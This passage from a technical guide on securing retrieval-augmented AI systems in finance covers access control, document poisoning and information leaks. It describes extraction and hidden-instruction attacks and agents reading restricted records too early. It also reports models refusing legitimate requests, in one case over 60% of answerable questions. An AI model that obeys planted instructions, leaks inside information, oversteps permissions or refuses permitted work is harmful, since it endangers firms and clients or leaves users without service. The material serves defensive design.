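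Using a model to decide each request has similar problems. *ARBITER* (2025) used a language model to filter material by role and reached 85% accuracy, which its designers considered too low for deployment. Liu and colleagues note that a simple fixed filter scored higher on the same task.

### Information barriers and confidential deals

An information barrier separates employees who hold MNPI from those who trade or advise on public securities. In Shen's example of how RAG could breach one, a sales trader asks for a summary of the bank's recent activity in a listed stock. The system reports trading volumes, then adds that the mergers team expects to sign a deal next Wednesday to sell the company. The trader now holds inside information despite having done nothing improper.

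Telling the model not to reveal confidential deals may not prevent this. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models separate what a recipient needs from sensitive material that arrives with it. In 125 simulated workplace tasks, nine models disclosed at least one sensitive item in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases. The model that disclosed sensitive items least often also left out almost half of the information the recipient needed. GPT-5 passed on 93% of the necessary information but disclosed something sensitive in 28% of cases. Newer models may do better, but larger models and more reasoning didn't solve the problem in these tests.

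An explicit instruction could lower those rates, but a bank can't tolerate even occasional disclosures of MNPI. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) recommends keeping sensitive information out of the model's instructions, however strongly they tell the model to protect it. The same reasoning applies to retrieved documents, since a model can't quote a deal memo it never received.

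*Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) describes two ways the bank can enforce the barrier: permission filters on one shared index, or a separate index for each side. Shen favors separate versions of the application for divisions that already have a barrier between them. Separate indexes offer more protection against a missing or faulty filter because the forbidden files aren't in the index being searched. But documents that both sides need are stored twice, and someone has to update both copies. A sensible compromise is to use separate indexes for the public and private sides, with filters for individual deals on the private side.

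Permissions also have to change as people join and leave deals. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposed design for governing AI in companies, includes expiring permissions and checks on the purpose of a request. A banker could get access to one company's files only for work on a particular deal, and only until that deal closes. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) argues that the system should respect the permissions of every participant in a shared conversation. In a group chat, it should retrieve only what all of them may read.

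Correct permissions can still produce a wrong answer. If the amendment is in another team's confidential folder, the filter removes it, and the system's answer is that the company can pay a dividend. The firm's policy calls for escalating this case without revealing that the amendment exists.

The gate can handle this without showing the amendment to the model. The version record shows that the original is no longer current, so the gate can stop the answer and send the case to someone who is allowed to see both documents. The analyst should receive a neutral message, such as "The system can't confirm the current terms. The legal team will reply." The firm should use the same message for missing files and unclear dates, because analysts would soon learn what it meant if it appeared only when a secret amendment existed.

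### When the model chooses its own searches

An agentic system needs authorization checks beyond the first search, because the model may start with the original agreement, follow a link to the amendment and then query a database of deals. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) cites a design that checks authorization at every step through a network of linked records. Under that design, permission to read the original agreement would not include permission to read the amendment.

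*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested whether agents can make such checks themselves. Each task has two versions with the same request, but the company's records authorize it in only one. An agent passes if it completes the authorized request and breaks no rule in the unauthorized version. In one example, an agent may open a supplier's confidential bank details only if the company has verified the supplier. An agent that opens an unverified supplier's details has broken the rule even if it then refuses to pay.

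GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest pass rate of the 11 model configurations at 59.8%, effectively tied with Gemini 4 Neon at 59.3%. Neon never took a forbidden action such as making a payment, but it read protected records too early in 34% of unauthorized cases. Astra read them too early in only 6% of those cases, but it refused or deferred 32% of legitimate requests. Across all the models, reading too early accounted for 78.3% of violations in unauthorized cases, while bad decisions by an agent that had enough evidence accounted for only 9.3%.

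These rates overstate the risk in ordinary work, because the researchers chose tasks partly based on how models had performed on them. They also ran a second set of tasks fixed in advance. On the 12 tasks with restricted records, four models passed 31% to 86% of the time without help. A short checklist of the conditions to confirm raised their pass rates to 97% to 100%.

The checklist is worth including because it takes almost no effort, but it still leaves the decision with the model. A better first step is to give the agent only the permissions of the person who asked, as Thornton and colleagues recommend, so that a premature attempt to open a restricted file fails. The checklist is then most useful for conditions that are hard to express in a permission list, such as whether a client has consented to a particular use of their data.

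An agent can also leak information through its searches. After reading about the suspended dividend, it might send a query naming the company and the suspension to an outside search engine. The firm can prevent this by blocking outside tools once a session has opened a document marked as MNPI.

### Private text in answers

Sometimes a user is allowed to ask questions of a collection but not to copy it or see the personal details in it. A hospital researcher, for example, might have permission to study treatment patterns but not to learn patients' phone numbers. Access control can't fully enforce these limits because the system has to retrieve the records to answer the questions.

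One common response is to block answers that copy the source. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that removed any sequence of eight terms matching a protected document. It eliminated long verbatim copying, but a simulated attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the previous reply, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from a system using Qwen3-8B. The filter might therefore protect a publisher's wording, but it would do little to protect material nonpublic information (MNPI), because the facts themselves must stay secret.

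Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-CT*, try to stop extraction before the model answers. They expect an ordinary question to match several records about equally well, and an attempt to extract someone's details to match one record much better than the rest. The defense works in five steps:

1. The retriever returns the k best passages, with similarity scores s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ sₖ.
2. The software converts the scores into shares that add up to 1: pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).
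3. It calculates how evenly the shares are spread, using normalized entropy: Ĥ = −(Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log k. A value of 1 means that all the passages match equally well.
4. It calculates the gap between the best two scores, s₁ − s₂, and rescales it to a value M̂ between 0 and 1.
5. It combines the two measures as A = α(1 − Ĥ) + βM̂, where α and β are weights, and blocks the question if A reaches a threshold, 0.5 by default.

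The researchers tested four kinds of attack on a collection of conversations between patients and doctors, using 100 prompts for each. Without a defense, between 69% and 93% of the prompts obtained at least one personal detail from a system using Llama 2. With RAG-CT, two of the attacks failed completely on all three models, and the two that involved refining the questions succeeded with 3% to 8% of prompts. Against the strongest attack, the best alternative was a rule-based filter, which let 29% to 55% of prompts succeed.

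Those figures count personal details, such as names and phone numbers. The strongest attack still extracted 50 to 67 distinct private passages from the protected systems, compared with 212 from the unprotected Llama 2 system. Those passages would matter to a bank too, because they could reveal confidential information that isn't personal data, such as loan terms.

The formula may also block legitimate questions. If similarity scores lie between 0 and 1 and the system retrieves three passages, as in the experiments, 1 − Ĥ can never exceed about 0.11. Unless α is large, the gap between the top two scores probably determines the result. In the loan-agreement system, "Can this company pay a dividend?" is a legitimate question about one contract, so one passage may well stand out and cause the question to be blocked. Lyu and colleagues don't report how many ordinary questions RAG-CT blocks, and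 the models they tested are several generations old. A firm could try RAG-CT in shadow mode on a collection of personal records, but it looks like a poor fit for questions about individual contracts.

Removing private details before indexing is safer when the task doesn't need them. The hospital researcher's collection could omit names and phone numbers. But anonymization isn't perfect. Liu and colleagues cite one method that still had a leakage rate of 0.17 on medical conversations and 0.33 on company emails.

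### False documents and hidden instructions

An attacker who can add documents to the collection may not need permission to read any of them. They could insert a false amendment, or a file with instructions that the model mistakes for the firm's own. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* points out that such a file can carry a low confidentiality label, so it passes every permission check.

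An allow-list of sources blocks the easiest way to get a harmful document into the collection. The loan system could accept contracts only from the legal department's archive and the official filing system, and ignore email attachments and web pages. This is practical for a narrow collection, but it doesn't help if someone alters a file inside an approved source, so restricting write access and requiring a second person's approval still matter.

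Automatic screening can check new documents for unusual wording or for vectors that match suspiciously many questions. How well it works depends heavily on whether the attacker knows about it. Liu and colleagues cite one guardrail that caught every attack in its test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless inputs. In another study, attackers who knew how the system worked got up to about 96% of their documents past a detector. A firm can reasonably use screening to catch careless attacks, but it shouldn't treat a document as approved just because it passed.

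Cross-checking compares several passages so that one false document can't decide the answer. Some methods guarantee a correct result if the attacker controls no more than a set number of passages. Cross-checking can fail when false documents support one another. In one study that Liu and colleagues cite, coordinated documents got past 70.3% of checks by multiple AI agents.

For loan agreements, a majority vote among the retrieved documents would also be the wrong method even without an attacker. The original contract, an old summary and last year's credit memo might all state that dividends are allowed, while only the amendment states otherwise. The system should give priority to the signed document in force and use the others to detect conflicts. If a supposed amendment contradicts all the other documents, the person responsible for it in the collection can confirm it with the bank that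 administers the loan.

To guard against hidden instructions, the system should separate data from commands. The prompt can mark retrieved passages as reference material and tell the model not to follow instructions inside them. This may help, but nothing forces the model to comply. Thornton and colleagues note that some recent defenses instead use rules enforced outside the model to limit what an agent may do with the data it reads. The loan system, for instance, doesn't need to send messages or edit files. If it can't do either, a hidden instruction could still distort an answer, but it couldn't make the system send the contract to anyone.

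Published results for all these defenses probably overstate how well they work. Of the 118 papers that Liu and colleagues reviewed, 108 reported better protection, and researchers almost always tested their own methods. Only 11 papers included an attacker who could ask several questions and adapt to the replies.

### Fetching figures from structured data

Some questions don't require a document search. For example, commercial databases list companies' revenue, with a label and reporting period for each figure. Fetching the figure from a database avoids extracting a table from a PDF and risking that the wrong row reaches the model.

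In *Bypassing Document Ingestion*, Mansouri, Pilla and colleagues (2026) tested this approach with data from the London Stock Exchange Group. They connected GPT-4o mini to the data through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for models to use outside tools. The model could call tools that returned items such as a balance sheet or an income statement. The test used 5,703 questions of the kind finance professionals ask.

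The system correctly answered 69.7% of the 990 questions about company financials and 50% of all the others. Its best result was 80.4%, on questions that needed several calculations. That figure covers only the 204 of 277 such questions for which an automatic judge rated the retrieved data relevant, so it is weak evidence of how often the whole process works.

The study didn't test a document-based system on the same questions, so it doesn't show that structured data is more accurate than RAG. The automatic scoring is also uncertain. The published figures imply that the system answered about 61% of financial questions correctly even when the judge rated the retrieved data as poor. The judge may have missed useful data or accepted weak answers. A current model would probably score higher, but it still couldn't retrieve information that isn't in the database, such as a missing contract clause.

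The investment firm could therefore send each question to the source that suits it. It would use the database to find how much a company paid in dividends last year, and the contract to check whether the company can pay them this year. Permissions matter for both sources, and so do dates, because a company can restate its accounts or amend a loan.

Some questions need both the documents and the database. A loan agreement may allow dividends only while the company's debt stays below 3.5 times its earnings. The database can supply debt and earnings, but contracts often define earnings differently, for example by excluding certain one-time costs. The system should take the definition from the agreement and tell the analyst if the database figure doesn't match it. Otherwise, it could calculate the ratio correctly from accurate figures and still be wrong about whether the dividend is allowed.

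## Checking answers against their sources and declining when evidence is weak

The retrieved passages may not contain enough to answer the question, or the model may write something that doesn't follow from them. Each problem needs its own check. The system should abstain, or decline to answer, when the evidence is weak, but if only one statement lacks support, it can often correct or remove that statement and still answer.

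The two problems can occur separately. A model could have both the loan agreement and its amendment and still get the end date of the suspension wrong. It could also write a convincing answer from memory without having either document.

### Similarity thresholds

The check that needs the least computation reuses the vectors from the search. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (Russo, Bombini and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers engineers' questions about European train-control specifications. The software calculates the cosine similarity between the question and each retrieved chunk, and rejects the question if the average is below 0.3. Once the model has written an answer, the software compares it with the same chunks and rejects the answer if the average similarity is below 0.5. The user sees a default message after either rejection. The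 team chose the two thresholds after a testing phase but doesn't report how often either check is wrong.

Averaging scores can cause the system to reject a good result. If three chunks score 0.70, 0.08 and 0.06, the average is 0.28, so the system would decline even if the first chunk answered the question exactly. Testers of the first release saw the default message unnecessarily. Later releases improved, and by the third, testers gave 62% of responses the top rating but still gave 15% the lowest, with both checks running.

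A bigger problem is that similarity mostly measures whether two texts are about the same thing, so "the company may pay dividends" can score as very similar to "the company may not pay dividends." In the loan case, the wrong answer would score well against section 7.2.

In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) set thresholds on a combination of similarity-based scores to catch about 95% of hallucinated answers, then counted how many faithful answers were also flagged. When the errors were artificial, made by swapping answers between questions, the method flagged no faithful answers. On two sets with errors written by language models, it flagged 100% and 88% of the faithful answers. A small language model acting as a judge flagged only 7% of the faithful answers in the first set, but caught just 67% of the hallucinations. With its threshold relaxed to catch the same 67%, the similarity method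 still flagged about 78% of faithful answers.

These are small tests by one researcher on older models, but the gap is large enough to matter. A similarity threshold is a reasonable way to reject questions unrelated to the collection, but it shouldn't be used to judge whether an answer is grounded. A firm testing a grounding check should also use errors its own model has made, because almost any method looks good when tested on swapped answers.

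### Whether the documents are sufficient

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) offers a more useful test. Retrieved text is sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question, and insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. For example, if the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

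Software can apply this test while the system is running, because the test doesn't require knowing the correct answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly labeled 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases when given instructions and one worked example.

Models that receive no such help often answer when they shouldn't. In the same study, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question when it had no documents but only 18.6% when it had some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84.1% to 52%. Part of that fall is desirable, since the documents answered many of the questions. But when the documents were insufficient, the models frequently gave wrong answers instead of declining.

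Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, tested over 30 models on questions whose evidence they had deliberately damaged, with defects such as ambiguity, contradictions, missing facts and false premises. A model passed only if it declined and gave the right reason. The best pass rate was 73.0% with a single document and 47.4% with several. GPT-4o rarely answered when it should have declined, but it refused more than 60% of the questions it could have answered. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) reports a similar tendency in Claude Sonnet 4, which did well on questions with weak evidence but sometimes declined when the evidence was good enough.

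Neither larger models nor longer reasoning solved the problem in RefusalBench. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better, but a firm shouldn't assume that its model will decline when it should.

The loan question is especially difficult because the evidence looks complete. *CLADE* (2026) cites research in which an instruction to abstain worked when passages were missing but failed when they were misleading. An old clause with no sign that it was amended is a misleading passage. A sufficiency classifier wouldn't help much either, because Section 7.2 supports a plausible answer. Joren and colleagues' definition of sufficiency explicitly allows for text that contains an incorrect answer, so the classifier would be correct to call the section sufficient.

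A firm can deal with this by writing a stricter test for each common type of question. To establish whether a contract permits something, the system might need three things:

- the clause itself
- every amendment in force on the date in question
- the definitions of the terms that the clause uses

Ordinary software can check for the amendments using the version records described earlier. A language model can check whether any definitions are missing.

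The system also has to judge the passages together. *SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) explains why scoring them one at a time fails. Suppose the draft answer is "yes" and the system has retrieved section 7.2, the amendment and three unrelated clauses. If the software uses the highest support score, section 7.2 alone is enough for the answer to pass. If it averages the scores, the three unrelated clauses dilute the amendment's contradiction. SURE-RAG instead records the strongest support, the strongest contradiction and the amount of disagreement as separate values. A simple statistical model then labels the answer as supported, refuted or lacking sufficient evidence.

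On a test built by removing or changing evidence, SURE-RAG had an average F1 of 0.91 across the three labels, compared with 0.65 for averaging and 0.73 for GPT-4o as a judge. But on HaluBench, a test of hallucination detection, SURE-RAG's F1 for unsafe answers was only 0.33, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4o. A firm therefore can't assume that a tool good at finding gaps in evidence will also be good at finding invented statements.

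### How often to decline

A system that declines more often usually makes fewer mistakes, but it is also less useful. Two measures describe the tradeoff. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers. Risk is the share of those answers that are wrong, or in Qiu and colleagues' version, not supported by the evidence. If the system answers only when a confidence score s is at least τ, then:

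coverage(τ) = questions with s ≥ τ / all questions

risk(τ) = bad answers with s ≥ τ / questions with s ≥ τ

The right threshold depends on how much a wrong answer costs. Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, give each correct answer 1 point, each wrong answer −k points and each abstention 0. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is p − k(1 − p). Answering is therefore worthwhile only when:

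p ≥ k / (k + 1)

With k = 4, the value they use, the system should answer only when it is at least 80% sure. If a wrong answer does as much harm as 19 correct answers do good, it should answer only when it is at least 95% sure. The next table applies three penalties to invented results for 1,000 questions.

| Threshold | Answered | Wrong | Risk | Score, k = 4 | Score, k = 19 | Score, k = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
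| Low | 900 | 45 | 5% | 675 | 0 | −3,600 |
| Medium | 700 | 14 | 2% | 630 | 420 | −700 |
| High | 400 | 4 | 1% | 380 | 320 | 0 |

Each threshold is best for one of the penalties. At the highest penalty, even the strictest system only breaks even, which suggests that a person should check every answer. The compliance team and the business have to agree on k, because no technical test can determine it.

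The rule also needs calibrated confidence scores, so that answers with a score of 95% are correct about 95% of the time. Asking the model how sure it is doesn't produce calibrated scores. Muhamed and colleagues found that over 73% of predictions came with maximum confidence, while accuracy was between 40% and 69%. A firm should instead set the threshold using questions whose answers experts have already written or approved.

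Joren and colleagues used the model's confidence together with the sufficiency label to predict hallucinations, which raised accuracy among the answered questions by 2% to 10%. They advise against declining every question with insufficient documents, because models still answered 35% to 62% of those correctly by remembering the answer, inferring it or guessing.

That advice suits general knowledge but is a poor fit for a loan agreement. A model that guesses on a yes-or-no question will be right about half the time, and the analyst would have no source to check. The loan system should decline whenever the documents are insufficient and use the confidence threshold only for the remaining questions.

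A system can decline most questions and still give unsupported answers. When SURE-RAG answered only the 30% of questions it was most confident about, the share of its answers that lacked support fell from 25.9% to 16.4%.

Commercial products differ greatly in how readily they decline to answer. Do Rosario and colleagues loaded the same 1,000 documents into three products and asked each the same 1,000 questions three times. When the products answered, they were correct 97% to 98% of the time. But 18 of the questions had no answer in the documents. The product from CustomGPT.ai, where the researchers work, answered those in 16.7% of trials, OpenAI's in 22.2% and Google's in 98.1%. The first two rates are too close to tell apart with so few questions, and the Google product ran a small, fast model with minimal reasoning.

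Google's product answered in 53 of its 54 trials on questions whose answers were missing from the collection, and 33 of those answers were correct. The model must have known the facts from training. An ordinary accuracy test would count those answers as successes, but a model can't know the terms of a private contract from training. A buyer can test for this problem by removing some documents from the collection and asking about their contents. The test should also include answerable questions, because a product may decline even when it has retrieved the answer. Such cases made up a third of the CustomGPT.ai product's failures in pilot runs.

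The system can sometimes give a partial answer. *CLADE* considers evidence that narrows an answer without settling it. If the loan system has the original agreement but can't confirm that the amendments are complete, it could quote the clause and state that it can't confirm the current terms. This would be unsafe where the gap is confidential, so those cases still need the neutral message.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

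Even with sufficient documents, a model can misread a date or add a detail of its own. Most current checkers look for such errors by splitting the answer into claims, because one sentence can contain both a correct statement and an incorrect one. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *FinGround*, built a checker of this kind for financial filings. It works as follows:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims and sorts them into six types, such as numerical, temporal, regulatory and computational.
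2. A second model matches each claim to the passage or table cell most likely to prove or disprove it.
3. A classifier labels the claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable.
4. For numbers, the software also compares the value, unit, period and company. For calculated figures, it finds the inputs and repeats the calculation.
5. The system rewrites claims that fail and adds citations. For high-stakes uses, it can remove them instead.

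Suppose the loan system has retrieved the right documents and drafts this answer:

> No. Section 7.2 permits dividends while debt is below 3.5 times earnings, but the first amendment suspends section 7.2 until the end of this year. Debt is currently 3.2 times earnings. The company paid $40 million in dividends last year. Lenders will probably lift the suspension early.

| Claim | Evidence | Result | Action |
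|---|---|---|---|
| Section 7.2 permits dividends while debt is below 3.5 times earnings | Section 7.2 | Supported; the number and the direction of the limit both match | Keep |
| The amendment suspends section 7.2 until the end of this year | First amendment | Contradicted; the suspension lasts until the end of next year | Correct the date |
| Debt is 3.2 times earnings | Database: debt of $640 million, earnings of $200 million | The arithmetic is right, but the agreement defines earnings differently | Remove, or explain the difference |
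| The company paid $40 million in dividends last year | Database: $25 million last year, $40 million the year before | Contradicted; the figure is from the wrong year | Correct the amount |
| Lenders will probably lift the suspension early | None | Unverifiable | Remove |
| The company can't pay a dividend this year | Section 7.2 and the amendment together | Supported | Keep |

The wrong end date doesn't affect the answer for this year, but it would mislead an analyst forecasting next year's dividends. The conclusion depends on two documents, so a checker that compares each claim with only one passage might wrongly reject it.

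Numbers need separate checks because a small change in wording can greatly change what a figure means. A general language check may accept "$40 million last year" when the passage gives that amount for a different year, because the company, amount and subject all match. It may also miss a table heading showing that amounts are in thousands. Guo and colleagues report that generic checks failed on ratios and margins even when given the correct passage.

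Their recalculation allows a 0.5% difference for rounding, which is sensible for most figures but not for one near a contractual limit. An answer that gives a ratio of 3.49 would pass if the recalculated value were 3.505, a difference of about 0.4%, even though only the lower ratio permits a dividend. The loan system should compare unrounded values whenever a figure determines whether the company has met a condition.

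Citations are easier to check in a RAG system than in a document of unknown origin because the cited clause has to be in the retrieved set. Ordinary software can confirm that the clause is there and compare any quotation with it word for word. A language model or a person still has to judge whether the clause supports the claim. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) points out that some commercial detectors return only a score for the whole answer, while others highlight suspicious text without showing the evidence. A reviewer can work much faster with a tool that links each claim to the relevant passage.

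Rewriting a claim can introduce a new error. In a check of 300 claims that FinGround had rewritten, 93.2% were faithful to the sources, but the rewriting introduced errors in 4.1%. If three or more claims fail, FinGround rewrites the whole answer, since repeated small repairs add to the risk of new errors.

Removing a failed claim can be worse than repairing it badly. If the checker deleted the sentence about the amendment because of its wrong date, the remaining text would state that section 7.2 permits dividends. A model asked to tidy up the answer might then change "no" to "yes". The system should therefore check the whole answer again after any edit. If the conclusion depends on the failed claim and the system can't repair that claim from the documents, it should block the answer and pass the case to a person.

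### How small error rates add up

A low error rate per claim can still spoil many answers. Suppose an answer contains ten claims, and each has a probability of 0.98 of being supported, independently of the others. The probability that all ten are supported is:

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

About 18% of answers would contain at least one unsupported claim. For 98% of answers to be fully supported, each claim would need a probability of about 0.998 of being supported.

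Real errors aren't fully independent, because one misunderstanding can affect several claims. But the estimate is close to the results in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026). One system in the study used GPT-5 to answer questions about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. It wrote about 18 claims per answer, and only 1.5% of the claims were unsupported. If errors were independent, about 24% of answers would contain at least one. The actual figure was 20.1%. Most of the affected answers in the study had just one unsupported claim.

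Shorter answers therefore contain fewer claims that could be wrong. For example, the loan system can be asked for only the conclusion, the clause and the amendment, without background on the company.

A checker that caught and fixed 90% of the unsupported claims in the ten-claim example would raise the share of fully supported answers from 82% to about 98%. But if it also flagged 5% of supported claims, about 40% of fully supported ten-claim answers would have at least one false alarm. Blocking every answer with a flagged claim would then make the system very frustrating to use. It's better to repair or highlight individual claims and block an answer only when a flagged claim affects its conclusion.

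### How well current checkers perform

The best published results in finance are good, but weaker for small numerical errors. On 1,200 answers with expert labels, FinGround's small checking model had a precision of 92.7% and a recall of 90.2%. Recall dropped to 71.4% when the wrong number was within 5% of the right one. An error of that size, such as a debt ratio of 3.4 instead of 3.5, could decide whether a dividend is allowed. Words such as "approximately" caused about half of the false alarms, and restated figures caused another 31%.

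Guo and colleagues also ran a four-week pilot in which 24 analysts asked 1,847 questions about company filings. The analysts found 27 hallucinations that the checker had missed, which the team reports as a miss rate of 3.8%. The true rate is probably higher, because analysts could report only the errors they noticed. More than half of the 27 involved calculations for which the system hadn't retrieved the necessary figures.

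A checker with good average accuracy can still miss many errors of a particular kind. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, generated nine kinds of error in answers about US company filings, including wrong entities, numbers, dates and regulatory requirements. A checker based on a language model was right 80.2% of the time overall, but it missed between 5.3% and 46.8% of errors, depending on the kind. A bank should ask for results by error type, since a checker that catches altered figures might miss an invented legal obligation.

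Chen and colleagues then raised overall accuracy to 95.6% by having the checker decide whether an answer was wrong before deciding what kind of error it contained. Accuracy would probably be lower in real use because the checker received the correct answer along with the source, and a working system has only the source.

They also found a flaw in PHANTOM, the benchmark that supplied their filings and questions. Its hallucinated answers average 76.5 words, compared with 35.0 for its faithful ones, so a checker could score well just by labeling long answers as hallucinated. Before relying on any test set, a firm can measure how well answer length alone predicts the labels.

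In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested whether AI agents could find faulty citations in court documents. They took excerpts from real briefs and inserted errors such as nonexistent cases, wrong page references, altered quotations and misstated rulings. They also added faulty case summaries written by language models. The agents could search legal databases and the web.

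| Agent | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 40.8% | 84.4% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 76.1% | 62.8% |

GPT-5 found more errors, but about six in ten of its flags were false alarms. Claude Code's flags were more reliable, but it missed more than a third of the errors. A law firm might prefer GPT-5 for a final check before filing, when a missed error could lead to sanctions, and Claude Code for routine drafts.

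GPT-5 found 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misstated rulings but only 52.8% of wrong page references, largely because free databases often lack the official page numbers. Missing data also caused false alarms. Of 132 correct citations that weren't in the main free database, GPT-5 wrongly flagged 25.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 65.9%. A checker for a RAG system should distinguish claims that a source contradicts from claims for which no source is available, as FinGround's three labels do.

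### Commercial legal research tools

The benchmarks above mostly test a checker on its own. Lawyers also need to know how often a finished product is wrong. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a Stanford study by Magesh and colleagues, was the first systematic test of leading legal research products. The researchers wrote over 200 legal questions and registered them in advance, so they couldn't choose the questions after seeing the results. They tested Lexis+ AI (LexisNexis), Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI (both Thomson Reuters), and GPT-4 for comparison, and reviewed the responses by hand.

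They counted a response as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or falsely claimed that a source supported a statement. This is broader than a groundedness check, since a response that accurately repeated an overruled decision could also count.

Das and colleagues summarize the legal tools' results as errors on about one query in six. Westlaw's tool hallucinated on roughly a third of queries, nearly twice as often as the other legal tools, and answered 42% accurately. Lawyers were paying for these products partly because they searched real legal sources, so these error rates are a strong reason to check the sources behind each answer.

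The study tested versions of the products from the first half of 2024. Vendors have had more than two years to change the models and the search behind them, so the figures shouldn't be used to rank today's versions. The questions were also written partly to expose weaknesses, so ordinary research might produce fewer errors.

Das and colleagues' test from August 2026 is newer, but it covered eight research systems rather than commercial products, each combining one of two retrievers with one of four models. The share of answers with at least one unsupported claim ranged from 8.3% to 48.3%. On a separate set of 142 questions written by a legal expert, GPT-4 often had fewer unsupported claims than the newer GPT-5, although GPT-5 was less likely to contradict the law outright.

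Questions with a false premise were especially difficult. One was about how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, which it does not. In the expert's set, the GPT-5 systems made unsupported claims in 23% to 39% of their answers to such questions. An analyst could easily ask a similar question about a loan, such as "When did the lenders approve this year's dividend?" The system should separately check whether the lenders approved the dividend before it looks for a date.

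### Grounded, true, complete and permitted

A grounded answer can still be wrong, as the superseded loan clause illustrates. In Guo and colleagues' results on FinanceBench, a set of 150 questions about company filings, 22.4% of GPT-4o's claims were contradicted or unverifiable. FinGround reduced this to 4.9%, but the share of correct answers rose only from 65.2% to 67.9%, so nearly a third of the answers were still wrong.

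The reverse also happens. A model may remember a true fact that isn't in the documents, and the checker will reject it.

An answer can also be grounded and true but leave out something important. "The company can't pay a dividend this year" is correct, but omits that the suspension continues through next year and that the debt limit will apply again afterward. Checking each claim in the answer won't reveal these omissions. *From Norms to Indicators (N2I-RAG)* (2026) describes a legal RAG system that separately checks whether the answer addresses the question. That check would catch an answer about share buybacks instead of dividends, but probably not a missing end date.

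Whether the answer is permitted is a separate matter, which the guardrail model and access controls have to decide.

To check that an answer is complete, the firm can use the same kind of list it uses to judge whether the documents are sufficient. For example, an answer about whether a contract permits a payment should give the clause, any amendment, the dates on which each applies and any remaining conditions. If the draft omits something on the list that the documents contain, the system can add it and run the claim check again.

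## Human review and escalation

An automatic check can hold an answer back, but someone still has to decide whether the firm should send it. Few firms can afford to have a person read every answer, so they have to choose in advance which answers to review and whether to do so before or after the user receives them.

### Four review tiers

How much human review an answer needs depends mostly on how much harm an error could do, whether it can be reversed, and who will read the answer. A mistake about whether a company can pay a dividend usually does more harm than a mistake about where a contract defines a term. The firm can correct a research note before anyone trades on it, but it can't undo a trade or a disclosure of material non-public information (MNPI). A colleague can check the answer against the contract, but a client may have only the answer.

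The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a draft from the body that coordinates financial authorities internationally, describes several forms of oversight. A person might approve every decision where accuracy matters more than speed, as with a health insurance claim. For routine work, a person might step in only when needed, for example when the system's confidence is low. The guidance isn't binding and leaves the choice to each firm. The investment firm could use four tiers:

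| Tier | When it applies | Example from the loan system |
|---|---|---|
| Send directly | A mistake would cost little and the user can easily check the answer | Which section defines "restricted payments" |
| Send, then sample | A mistake would matter, but the firm could correct it before anyone acts | Whether a contract permits a dividend, for early research |
| Approve first | Someone will soon act on the answer, the action is hard to reverse, or the reader is outside the firm | The same dividend answer in a final investment memo or a letter to a client |
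| Never give | The system must not supply this content, even with a reviewer's approval | An undisclosed suspension, a recommendation to buy the shares, or advice on hiding a payment from lenders |

The dividend answer appears in two tiers because its risk depends on how it is used. The system can't infer that use from the question, so it has to prompt the user to say whether the answer is for research, a decision or a client. Some analysts will choose "research" to avoid waiting. The firm can limit this by requiring approval whenever someone copies the answer into a memo template or a client message. Where a supervisor already has to approve a client message, the two approvals can happen together.

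Any answer that fails a check should move to the approval tier, however minor the question. These tiers are the firm's own, separate from the risk tiers that US bank examiners apply.

### Who decides, and by when

According to the Financial Stability Board's draft, oversight is meaningful only if the people doing it have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. The draft also recommends that the firm document who is responsible at each stage and assign monitoring to staff who didn't design the system. The next table shows how this could work for the loan system, with example deadlines.

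| Role | What this person decides | Deadline | What this person can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer, a credit analyst from another team | Whether to approve, correct or reject an ordinary flagged answer | Two hours | Answers about one borrower |
| Lawyer who owns the loan documents | Which text is in force and what it means | End of the day | Any document in the collection |
| Compliance officer | Whether an answer discloses MNPI or amounts to advice | 30 minutes for a possible disclosure, otherwise end of the day | The whole system |
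| Engineer on call | Whether a technical fault is affecting other answers | 15 minutes | The whole system |

Each reviewer needs a deputy. If a reviewer misses a deadline, the case should go to the deputy and the answer should stay blocked. A system that releases answers when time runs out would release the most unreviewed answers when reviewers are busiest. The head of the trading desk can ask for a faster decision but shouldn't be able to overrule compliance.

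Staff may hesitate to switch off a system that colleagues depend on, so a partial shutdown is useful. The draft describes "kill switches" that range from a complete stop to a gradual return to human operation. The loan system could have a search-only mode, in which analysts receive the relevant clauses and work out the answer themselves. That would contain a fault in the base model. If the fault is in the permissions, searching is also unsafe, so the whole system has to stop. One authorized person should be able to stop it, but restarting it should require two, including someone from compliance.

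### What the reviewer should see

A citation that matches the answer isn't enough for a reviewer, because the cited clause may no longer apply. The review screen therefore needs more:

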